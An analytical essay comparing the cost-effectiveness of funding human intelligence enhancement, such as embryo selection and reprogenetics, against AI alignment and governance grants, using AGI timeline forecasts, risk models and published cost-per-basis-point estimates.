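If only much abler people can solve alignment, they must be educated and working before anyone builds an AI system that escapes human control. In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes much of the objection that they would come too late, writing that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that learns and improves itself so well that it would probably take over the world soon after its creation. His case for funding depends on the chance that AGI comes later, and on how much a few years' head start would then help.

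### Adding up the delay

Researchers must first develop a method much stronger than the embryo selection now sold. The FAQ calls reprogenetics "already fairly close to being technically feasible" but gives no date.

Bans on germline editing could add to the wait, though Mother Jones reports that China issued rules in 2025 that could allow "manipulating human reproductive cells" under the supervision of its health authorities. Parents and regulators may also want to see a few healthy enhanced children before thousands more are born. Benson-Tilsen needs thousands because some of the children would also have to be wise and persistent by chance, which is more likely in a large group.

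IVF and pregnancy take about a year, and Benson-Tilsen estimates that growing up takes another 15 to 20 years. Even von Neumann took his doctorate at 22, so 20 is an optimistic age to start serious research.

The research itself also takes time. In a model published in 2022, Benson-Tilsen supposes that the enhanced researchers must complete ten stages, one after another, that take two years each on average.

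If a strong method became usable in 2036, a date chosen only for illustration, the first children would be born in 2037 and reach 20 in 2057, and on average they would solve alignment in 2077. If the laboratory work took five years instead of ten, they would solve it in 2072. An enhanced cohort could help in other ways before then, such as by arguing well for a ban on dangerous AI, but would be unlikely to do so before the 2050s.

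A credible plan to enhance human intelligence might have some effect before any enhanced people grow up, by weakening AI companies' excuse for building dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this effect is "presumably not very large", since many of the people building it also want money, power or status.

### Whether enhancing adults would be quicker

A method that worked on adults would cut about 21 years from this total. If reprogenetics needs ten years of development, an adult method that needed 30 would produce more capable researchers at about the same time. Someone who expects AGI soon might therefore want to put all the enhancement money into adult methods.

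Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult enhancement himself if he believed it could succeed within a couple of decades, and that he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such an effort, he doubts that adult methods would be faster. Geneticists can learn which variants go with higher intelligence by comparing living people, but nobody has comparable data on changes to adult brains. A researcher who tried such a change would wait perhaps a year for one result from one volunteer, whose test score may have improved through practice. The volunteer might also need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking that the change made possible.

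Benson-Tilsen concludes that adult enhancement could take decades to develop, though he adds that he "could easily be wrong". Animal testing is little help, because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people. The adult brain has also pruned many of its connections, and it no longer runs the developmental programme that helps a growing brain adjust to a genetic change. A tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in a brain implant might take several years, and a large effect might need several such increases.

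One reader of the FAQ argued that enhancing adults is easier to defend politically and legally because they can consent, and that researchers would learn sooner whether it works. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhancing adults is far less technically feasible than reprogenetics. But he assumes that reprogenetics needs no full test because natural genetic variation in living people already provides the evidence. Another reader feared that genetic effects might stop adding up when a laboratory combines hundreds of them. If so, researchers would have to watch enhanced children develop before they could improve the method, and each round of testing would take many years.

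The 21 years matter more if the risk of an AI catastrophe is higher. Suppose that an adult method and a reprogenetic method take equally long to develop, and that each year carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet. The world is then about three times as likely to last until the adult method has produced its first researchers as until the reprogenetic method has. At 10 per cent a year, it is about nine times as likely. A donor who expects AGI soon should therefore accept a much lower chance of technical success from an adult method, provided that it would not take decades longer to develop.

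### What a few years are worth

In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, published under the name tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen models how much safer the world becomes if a plan that would prevent an AI catastrophe starts n years earlier.

Let the plan take t years, with probability density g(t), since nobody knows how long it will take. Let F(u) be the probability, as we see it today, that AI has caused ruin by year u. Someone can start the plan in year s or in year s + n. If it takes t years, it finishes in year s + t or in year s + n + t. The earlier start makes a difference only if ruin would have come between those two dates. The probability of that is F(s + n + t) − F(s + t). Averaging over all the possible lengths of the plan gives

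benefit = ∫ g(t) [F(s + n + t) − F(s + t)] dt.

Now suppose that the yearly risk, f, is about the same throughout the period in which the plan might finish. The difference in brackets is then f times n whatever t is. The probabilities in g(t) add up to one, so the whole expression reduces to

benefit ≈ f × n.

If f is 0.5 per cent a year and the plan finishes two years sooner, the probability of ruin falls by one percentage point. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb is that finishing n years sooner reduces the probability by n/2 or n/3 percentage points, which implies an f between a third and a half of one per cent a year.

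The f in this formula is today's estimate of the risk around the date when the plan would finish, which can be very different from the risk next year. Suppose again that each year carries a 5 per cent chance of ruin if ruin hasn't happened yet. The probability that ruin comes in the fifty-first year from now is only about 0.4 per cent, because there is a 92 per cent chance that it will have come before then. High risk in the near future therefore lowers the value of a slow plan.

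The formula also depends on several assumptions, most of which Benson-Tilsen states. It assumes the plan will work, so a donor who thinks enhanced people have a one-in-three chance of solving alignment should divide the result by three. It also assumes ruin is certain without the plan, so a similar multiplication reduces the result further if another solution might come first.

The assumption that the plan and the arrival of AGI are independent is harder to correct for. Enhanced people might join AI companies and bring the danger forward, and better AI tools might speed up the biology. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that some people will doubt that anyone could speed up such a plan by five or ten years. For example, a grant might save two years on making eggs from skin cells without bringing the first births any closer, if doctors are waiting for proof that editing is safe.

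His worked example uses the ten stages of research. He assumes that enhanced people cannot solve alignment in the first 20 years after the method exists, and that they then take another 20 years on average. With a yearly risk of 5 per cent, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the probability of ruin by 1.8 percentage points. With a yearly risk of 3 per cent, the reduction is 3.1 points.

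In the same model, the gain drops to 0.3 points at a rate of 10 per cent a year, because ruin would usually come long before the enhanced people finished their work. At 2 per cent it is about 3.5 points, close to the maximum, and at 1 per cent it falls to 3.0, because there is less need to hurry. Bringing enhancement forward is therefore worth most to someone who expects dangerous AI in a few decades.

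### What current forecasts imply

In Forecasting Research Institute survey results published in June 2026, the median AI expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. This implies a 40 per cent chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100, an average of 0.8 percentage points a year.

If one in five AGI arrivals is ruinous, f is 0.16 per cent a year, and finishing the enhancement plan five years sooner lowers the probability of ruin by 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points. Donors can compare grants by dividing each grant's cost by the number of basis points by which it lowers that probability.

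Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, have given median dates of 2028 and 2030 for very capable AI.

A median alone does not determine the risk in 2077. The simplest assumption is that the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays constant, so if the median is six years away, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every six years. Under this assumption, the Metaculus median leaves about a 7 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2050, the 2030 median about 2 per cent, and the 2028 median almost none.

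| Forecast | Chance that AGI arrives in a given year around 2077 | Gain from finishing five years sooner, if one arrival in five is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.8% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Metaculus, median 2032, steady yearly chance | 0.03% | 0.03 points |
| AI Futures, median 2030, steady yearly chance | 0.002% | 0.002 points |
| AI Futures, median 2028, steady yearly chance | almost zero | almost zero |

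Real forecasts usually have longer tails than this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, has given a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but about a one-in-ten chance that it will come after 2050. If that tenth were spread evenly over the following 50 years, the chance would be 0.2 per cent a year and the gain would be 0.2 percentage points, a hundred times the figure in the table for the same median. The value of enhancement depends mostly on this tail, and forecasters have little reason to estimate it carefully and little evidence to use.

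Two points also weaken the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could become dangerous before it met that standard. Both points would move risk from the 2070s to earlier years and so reduce f.

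A higher chance of ruin would increase the gain. The one-in-five figure is only an assumption, and Benson-Tilsen would put it close to 100%. If every arrival were ruinous, the gain from the same five years would be four percentage points, using the experts' dates.

### Benson-Tilsen's own dates

Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) puts the probability of AGI at 3 to 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years and at 40 to 45 per cent over the 45 years after that. His median was about 2075, with some weight on much later dates, though he warned that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take. On these figures, f is between 0.9 and 1 per cent a year for several decades. He also wrote that everyone dies if AGI comes, so on his view finishing five years sooner would be worth nearly five percentage points of survival probability.

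Mother Jones reported in 2026 that he puts the odds at about 20 per cent by 2050. The article's wording leaves it unclear whether he meant the odds of AGI arriving or of an AGI turning on humanity. Most forecasters would give very different numbers for the two, but he expects the second to follow the first quickly. His 2023 figures imply a 14 to 27 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the 2026 estimate is consistent with them on either reading.

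Benson-Tilsen defends the long wait by arguing that today's AI gets most of its skill from human examples. It may therefore look much closer to general intelligence than it is, because it has copied the results of human thought without the ability that produced them. He points out that AI systems need much more data than people do and have difficulty coming up with good new concepts. He also doubts that AI which writes code will speed up research much, because he thinks the most important research never depended mainly on coding.

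In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen debated AI timelines with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who put the probability of AI that improves itself rapidly and without limit at around 50 per cent by 2029. Demski agreed that the language models of the time did badly on novel problems, but answered that AI companies had twice found a new training method when an old one was reaching its limits. They first trained models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and later on problems whose answers a computer can check, so that human examples no longer limit a model in those subjects.

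A participant in the debate compared the obstacles to AGI to a game of whack-a-mole, in which another problem appears whenever one is solved. Demski replied that AI developers can keep trying, since a failed attempt to make AI more capable sets them back little. They also would not have to solve every problem themselves, because an AI that was good enough at AI research could take over the work.

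Events since then have favoured Demski on at least one point. In 2026 an AI system disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. It did so by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had linked before, which is hard to describe as copying. The result does not settle whether AI can choose its own questions or invent whole theories, but a donor should now give Benson-Tilsen's median of 2075 less weight than when he wrote it.

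### Whether to fund for late dates

A donor who accepts all these uncertainties still has to decide how much to spend preparing for AGI that comes late. Many people who work on AI risk think early dates deserve extra attention. If AGI arrives in two or three years, few people will have had time to prepare, and the danger may be greater because events move faster. Plans for early dates can also be more precise because planners know what today's models and companies look like. Proponents of this view add that work done for an early arrival will often still be useful if AGI comes late, while work that takes decades is worthless if it comes early.

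Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this view. Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, compares how much good a person or donor could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time lets a movement train people, invest money and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that such a future would be worth 55 to 90 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have gained influence by 2045. It calls the paper a rough research note and is not confident in the results.

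For work that reduces the risk of AI takeover, Forethought concludes that people who can already do research have the most influence if AI comes soon, and that funders have the most if it comes towards the end of a two-to-ten-year range. This gives donors a reason to look beyond the next two years, but it gives little support to enhancement, because even Forethought's latest date, 2045, is 12 years before children born in 2037 would turn 20. By then, Forethought expects governments and other donors to be spending much more on the problem, so each additional dollar would achieve less.

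Forethought's argument from growing resources does leave out the time enhanced people need to grow up. A donor who invests money now can hire more researchers in 2045 than she can today, but she can't hire an enhanced 20-year-old unless that person was born 20 years earlier. If enhanced people are going to matter in the 2060s, someone has to develop the method in the 2030s, and later donations couldn't make up for a delay.

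The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning around both early and late arrival of AI that could transform the world. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a century. He thinks governments should prepare much harder for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk give too little support to projects that take five or more years to produce results. He estimates that AI has about a one-in-five chance of making a five-year project useless, so the project keeps 80 per cent of its expected value and is still the better choice if it would otherwise do several times as much good as a quick one. He recommends that different people prepare for different dates, so that nobody has to hedge against all of them.

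The same calculation is much less favorable to enhancement. If the first enhanced researchers start work in 2057, the chance that AI arrives first is well over 50% under Ord's distribution. A grant would lose between half and nine-tenths of its value before any other discount, so to match a quick project, it would have to do two to ten times as much good in the worlds where it is not too late. Ord does not propose enhancement himself, and he has cited researchers' unwillingness to create genetically superior people as an example of a moral norm that successfully restrains a technology.

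Benson-Tilsen replies to people who expect AGI soon that if it arrives in five years and alignment is as hard as he believes, almost nothing a donor does will help. He argues that people should play for their "outs", a card player's term for the few cards that could still win a losing hand, even if each is unlikely to come up. He also thinks donors make a collective mistake when each separately funds the projects that look best on the most likely timeline. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they leave a project that would help in 30 years with no funding.

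How persuasive this is depends on how hard one thinks alignment is, so people with the same timelines can fund different things. Someone who thinks existing methods have a fair chance of working should expect an extra year of preparation to help a great deal if AGI comes soon, and has less need for a long shot. Someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that alignment is hopeless without abler people should care mainly about futures that leave time for such people to exist, however unlikely those futures are.

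Advanced AI could also develop enhancement itself. If AI becomes better than people at biology and stays under control, it could work out in a few years what human laboratories would take decades to learn, so a grant made now would achieve little. The grant would come too late to help if AI escapes control. Benson-Tilsen accepts that someone who expects AGI to be safe may also expect it to make current work on reprogenetics obsolete.

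AI systems short of AGI could also reduce the time a grant saves. Suppose they make stem-cell research three times as fast from 2030. A 2026 grant that saves three years of work at today's pace would then save only about one calendar year if that work would otherwise have been done in the 2030s, so n in the formula falls from three to one. Children would still take as long to grow up, so faster research would bring the whole plan forward by a few years at most.

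In some scenarios, AGI arrives long before the greatest danger. One commenter on the FAQ expects that language models may be able to build their own successors without human help soon after 2031, but that each generation will learn slowly, and that reaching a system far beyond human ability may take many years. Enhanced people could still be useful then, although they would have to compete with machines that could do most research. Benson-Tilsen thought this scenario was an odd middle ground and doubted that he would call such a process AGI.

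### What a halt to AI development changes

All of these calculations assume that AI development continues. A halt would move the risk to the later years that matter for enhancement. The table gives the reduction in the probability of ruin, in percentage points, from a grant that lets the plan finish in 50 years instead of 55. It assumes that a halt begins now and removes all risk while it lasts, and that the old yearly risk returns when it ends. It also assumes that every AGI would be ruinous without the plan and that the plan is sure to work.

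| Length of halt | Yearly risk of 5% when there is no halt | Yearly risk of 10% when there is no halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 15 years | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 years | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 50 years | 22.6 | 41.0 |
| 60 years | 0 | 0 |

The gain rises steeply as the end of the halt gets closer to the date when the enhanced people would finish, because the world is then more likely to last until the five years that the grant saves. Saving those years gains nothing if the halt is certain to outlast the plan, but very long halts are seldom certain to last that long. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, and expects more leaks to open until someone repairs the hull. On that view, the risk would never fall to zero, and would grow as computers improved and governments lost interest in enforcement.

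He also argues that reaching the solution one year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last one year longer. In this model that is exactly true as long as the pause ends before the plan finishes, because either change removes one year of exposure to the risk. A donor can therefore compare the cost of the two. Extending the pause could easily be cheaper, and it would also give ordinary researchers more time and protect people if enhancement failed.

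The table also shows that, for someone with short timelines, most of the expected benefit of enhancement comes from a halt that will probably not happen. If the yearly risk of AGI is 10 per cent, which puts the median less than seven years away, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a 30-year halt, the halt contributes 0.5 percentage points to the expected gain (a tenth of 5.0). The case without a halt contributes 0.2 (nine-tenths of 0.2, rounded), so the halt accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. If only one AGI in five would be ruinous, the total falls from 0.7 points to about 0.14, and that still assumes that enhanced people would succeed and that a grant could save them five years.

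## What another dollar buys in alignment and governance

An enhancement grant competes with the research and policy grants the same donor could make instead. Given the Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI, finishing an enhancement plan five years sooner would reduce the risk of ruin by about 80 basis points, if the plan worked and AGI had a one-in-five chance of being ruinous. To judge whether a grant towards such a plan is a good buy, a donor needs to know what it costs to reduce the risk by one basis point through research or policy.

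### How to price a basis point

An estimate starts from the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody did the work. The estimator then guesses what share of that risk the field can remove. If the baseline is 10 per cent (1,000 basis points) and ten years of work costing $10 billion would remove a twentieth of it (50 basis points), the average cost is $200 million per basis point.

The next grant will usually buy less than that average, because earlier researchers have already taken many of the most promising problems. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a short modelling exercise, shows how much this can matter. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 of them make a basis point. The model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* supposes that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns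 diminish along a logarithmic curve:

reduction with n people = 20% × ln n ÷ ln 100,000.

With 350 people at work, the formula gives a total reduction of about 10 percentage points, or 290 microdooms per person, but one more person adds only 49. With 1,100 people, the average is about 110 and the next person adds 16, so the average overstates the value of the next career about sevenfold. The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple" and assumes that the risk from AI is above 20 per cent. The argument that the next person adds less than the average does not depend on these models. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* divided the whole field's chance of success by its headcount, and a commenter replied that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000.

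An estimator also has to consider room for more funding, the amount a field can absorb before extra money does little. If every good researcher already has a job and a generous computing budget, the next million dollars may only raise salaries or go unspent.

### The published figures

In 2021 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much it was worth spending to remove one basis point of existential risk. The answers ran from $100 million to more than $70 billion. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere 2026), written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, explains why they differed so much. Some people put a price on the lives at stake. Others, including NunoSempere, worked out how much a donor could spend before a global health charity became the better choice. A donor who has already set money aside for existential risk needs to know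 the lowest price at which anyone can remove a basis point. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. He would pay $6,000 for good ones if he had to, but he shouldn't, because he can get excellent ones for under $500.

The $100 million figure came from a forum user called Linch, who was thinking about the grants then available. Linch would have funded work at that price, and leaned weakly against funding it at $1 billion. In 2022 Linch added that the numbers were off the cuff, and worried that people would rely on them too heavily. Even so, NunoSempere mentions an unpublished set of prices worked out backwards from Linch's answer, and $100 million now appears in forum discussions as the standard for a good bet.

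NunoSempere gives his own lower and upper limits for judging the cost per unit of existential risk reduction. The lower limit assumes that donors spend all their existential-risk money, which he puts at $3–15 billion, and cut a risk of 7 to 30 per cent to zero. A grant that reduces risk at that cost would be excellent. The upper limit assumes that a project employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe. A grant that costs more than that per unit of risk reduction is probably a waste of money.

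NunoSempere also estimates the cost of technical AI safety research to date. He assumes that the field has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that it has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years on average. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The assumed risk reduction widens this range the most, because it varies 200-fold, compared with 33-fold for the number of people and about twofold for pay and career length. No one can measure the reduction, and he chose its range by judgement. SoGive's editors added that the true reduction might be larger and the careers much shorter, both of which would lower the cost per basis point.

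Because the range is so wide, it matters how a donor averages it. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion. A $100 million grant then buys either 100 basis points or a tenth of one, which averages to about 50, at an effective price of $2 million each. The typical cost can therefore be far higher than the one a donor should use in an expected-value calculation. In NunoSempere's simulations, the median cost is $26.7 million, but averaging the basis points bought per million dollars gives a price of about $7.4 million. The lower price comes mostly from the optimistic simulations, so a donor who relies on it is trusting the assumptions that are hardest to check.

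*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) counts researchers instead of dollars and gives a low case and a median case. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. In the median case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 per cent chance of lowering it by five points. At $150,000 per researcher per year, each basis point of expected risk reduction costs $30 billion in the low case and $7.5 million in the median case. Most of this 4,000-fold gap comes from the guesses about how much risk the researchers remove.

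There is at least one published estimate for political giving. In October 2025 Eric Neyman wrote *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, about a New York state legislator who was running for Congress and had championed a state law on advanced AI. According to figures a reader drew from the post, raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point cost $85,000 to $105,000, and his election would lower existential risk by two basis points. At that rate, raising his chance by 100 points would cost about $10 million, or $4–5 million per basis point of risk. Past campaigns can inform the cost of changing an election result, but the two basis points are a guess about what one sympathetic member of Congress could achieve, and halving them would double the cost per basis point. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* dates the election to 23 June 2026, so that opportunity has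 passed.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman, one congressional campaign | Winning lowers the risk by two basis points | $4–5 million |
| NunoSempere, ambitious limit | All available money removes all the risk | $5.4 million (1.5 to 13) |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median case | 2,500 researchers remove 2.5 points in expectation | $7.5 million |
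| NunoSempere, technical safety so far | The field has removed 0.01 to 2 points | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Linch, 2021 | Judgement of the grants then available | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, an illustrative default in its model | $8–20 billion removes 0.6 points | $133–333 million |
| NunoSempere, upper limit | A worldwide project prevents a certain catastrophe | About $3 billion |
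| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | 10,000 researchers remove 0.01 points in expectation | $30 billion |

Training programmes have more detailed models, though these don't estimate risk reduction in basis points. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that measure output in quality-adjusted research years, which count a year of work for more when the research is better. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to a summer-school-style fellowship, an online course, a university student group and undergraduate stipends. A companion analysis found that programmes for professionals compared well with paying a talented scientist for a year or a doctoral student for five. One input was the relative worth of the scientist and the student, and a reader of the student-programs paper could not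 find the source of the scientist's tenfold advantage in the published code. The models help someone choose between a course and a stipend. To compare either with enhancement, a donor would still have to decide how much risk a research year removes, and the other estimates also disagree on that.

### Setting the bar

Most of these figures are averages over a whole field, or limits. To price the next grant, a donor can apply the sevenfold correction that the logarithmic curve gives for a field of 1,100 people. NunoSempere's $7.4 million for technical safety becomes about $50 million, and his median of $26.7 million becomes about $190 million. Linch's $100 million lies between the two. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the correction depends on a curve chosen for convenience, but $100 million per basis point is a reasonable central estimate of the bar enhancement has to beat. The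 uncertainty is at least tenfold in each direction. An enhancement grant estimated at $10 million per basis point on careful assumptions would deserve serious attention, but one at $5 billion would not.

The bar could be too demanding if alignment research does harm as well as good. NunoSempere models only the benefits, and notes that people concerned about AI safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers research on how models work internally less likely to backfire. But he thinks the MATS training programme is probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average, because it selects people carefully. A donor who can find unusually good grants should set a higher bar for enhancement than $100 million.

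### The case that advocacy is neglected

Few estimates exist of what another dollar buys in policy work. The reader who converted Neyman's figures called public calculations as thorough as his "vanishingly rare". In a 2025 landscape analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens instead argues for policy work on the grounds that it is neglected. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts spending on getting safety ideas adopted at under 10 per cent of spending on research. Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe's count from LinkedIn profiles, which found three governance researchers for every advocate.

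He argues that research lowers risk only when a government or company acts on it, so someone has to draft the legal clauses, brief the officials and persuade the public, and few people do. He also thinks research suits a world with plenty of time. A field can spend ten or twenty years writing reports before experts agree on how to govern AI, and by then it may be too late. His two main recommendations are to talk to policymakers about AI risk and to write legislation.

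If returns are logarithmic, and advocacy receives a tenth as much money as research but could achieve as much in total, the next dollar does ten times as much good in advocacy. The advantage disappears if advocacy could achieve only a tenth as much, or if it often backfires. Dickens thinks campaigners have encouraged people to build AI by stressing its importance, and that they could avoid this by stressing its dangers. His review of protests found that peaceful ones raised public support. However, some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and he says he does not understand why.

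The funding comparison is rough. Dickens set out to survey the whole field but closely examined only two parts, advocacy about existential risk and the treatment of animals after advanced AI arrives. He had three months and no background in policy, and he writes that he made no serious attempt to measure how funding is split between research and advocacy. His case that the imbalance exists is plausible, but the tenfold ratio is too uncertain to use directly to calculate a price per basis point.

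### How much money and how many people

Since then, research funding has grown fast. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is the largest funder in the field and gives mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

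Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Their combined totals are about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, accounts for $200 million of the 2026 figure. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million, but it had not published a list of the grants as of 1 November.

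Spending by governments and companies is harder to count. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund for alignment research of more than £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, but Manifund found no breakdown by contributor. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government safety institutes have had difficulty keeping staff. AI companies do not usually report safety research separately from other spending, and some of it, such as making a chatbot refuse harmful requests, is also ordinary product development.

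A September 2025 count put the staff of AI safety organisations at about 600 people on technical work and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count includes the safety teams of some AI companies and governments. Several researchers objected that it omits many Chinese groups and academics who do safety work without using the label, and that it includes staff of broad institutes who mostly study other subjects. The real number is probably higher.

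Even if the field grew by half in the following year, the 2026 philanthropic total would exceed $1 million per person. Many of the grants cover several years and pay for expensive computing, so this figure isn't average pay, but it does suggest that people have become scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving likewise says that its giving is limited mainly by its own staff's time, and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

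If Coefficient Giving would have funded a smaller donor's chosen project anyway, her $1 million in effect pays for the best project it would otherwise have turned down. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep refusing even good proposals, so her money can still fund good work. But twelve days after a first conversation, it approved a $10 million grant for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. This suggests that an excellent project with a capable founder no longer waits long for money.

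The next few years could bring far more money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI might create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Paying out a tenth each year would give nearly $40 billion, only part of which would go to AI safety. TNW points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Berger told Smith that he has "basically no idea" how much Coefficient Giving will handle. An essay on the blog The Counterfactual argues that donors could not use sums like these well just by expanding existing training programmes and research groups.

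More money for alignment would make enhancement compare more favourably. On the logarithmic curve, tripling a field's resources cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, so a cost of $100 million per basis point would rise to $300 million. For now, timing favours alignment, since Coefficient Giving values a dollar today above a dollar in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. A donor who expects the new money could reasonably fund alignment today and expect the comparison with enhancement to become closer later.

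### What society as a whole should spend

Whether the world spends enough on AI risk in total is a separate question. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) addresses it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the method governments use for road safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year of GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP.

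In his model, people divide their income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. With a cautious η of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a v of 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

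In Jones's fuller baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. When he varied the assumptions across ten million simulations, the average was 8.1 per cent. In a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. These estimates count only people alive today. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones's practical conclusion is to spend at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

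The high percentages call for some caution. In the baseline, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs the average American about $134,000. It lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones's equations seem to count only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years count, the same formula gives an optimal spending level of zero in the baseline. The optimum is positive again if the risk is several times higher, or if people also care about one future generation. The case for large spending can therefore survive, but it needs stronger assumptions than Jones makes.

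Even with perfect accounting, the model could not rank grants, because it has only one kind of spending and Jones assumes how well that spending works. The baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. That comes to more than $1 trillion per basis point, about ten thousand times Linch's price. Impatient_Longtermist, a forum user, shared the paper under the title *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of over a thousand). A shortfall of that size would be a reason for governments to spend much more, but someone who accepted every number in the model could still put the whole budget into alignment research, treaty verification or enhancement.

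## What a dollar buys in enhancement, on the same scale

An enhancement grant has to reduce AI risk for less than about $100 million per basis point to beat the alignment and governance grants it would displace. Nobody has published such a figure for enhancement. Geneticists have estimated how many IQ points a method would add to a child, and advocates have guessed what some of the experiments still needed would cost. A donor would also have to estimate how much sooner the grant would make the method available and how much an enhanced cohort would reduce AI risk.

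### What choosing among embryos adds

Nearly all the published estimates concern embryo selection. The average gain from implanting the highest-scoring embryo is

gain in IQ points = 15 × √(R² ÷ 2) × m.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the polygenic score explains. The formula halves R² because only about half of the population's genetic variation appears among embryos with the same parents. The last term, m, is the expected gap, in standard deviations, between the highest-scoring embryo and the group's average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

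In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the IQ gain from selecting embryos with a nearly perfect score. They assumed that common variants explain at most half of the variation in IQ, which makes R² 0.5. Choosing the better of two embryos would then add 4.2 points, the best of ten 11.5, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Repeated selection would add much more. A laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, with no births in between. Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling was 65 points for five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten and 130 points for ten rounds. Each round leaves less variation to select from, so the real gains would be lower. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Shulman with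 first describing the technique in 2009 and gives its theoretical gain as several standard deviations.

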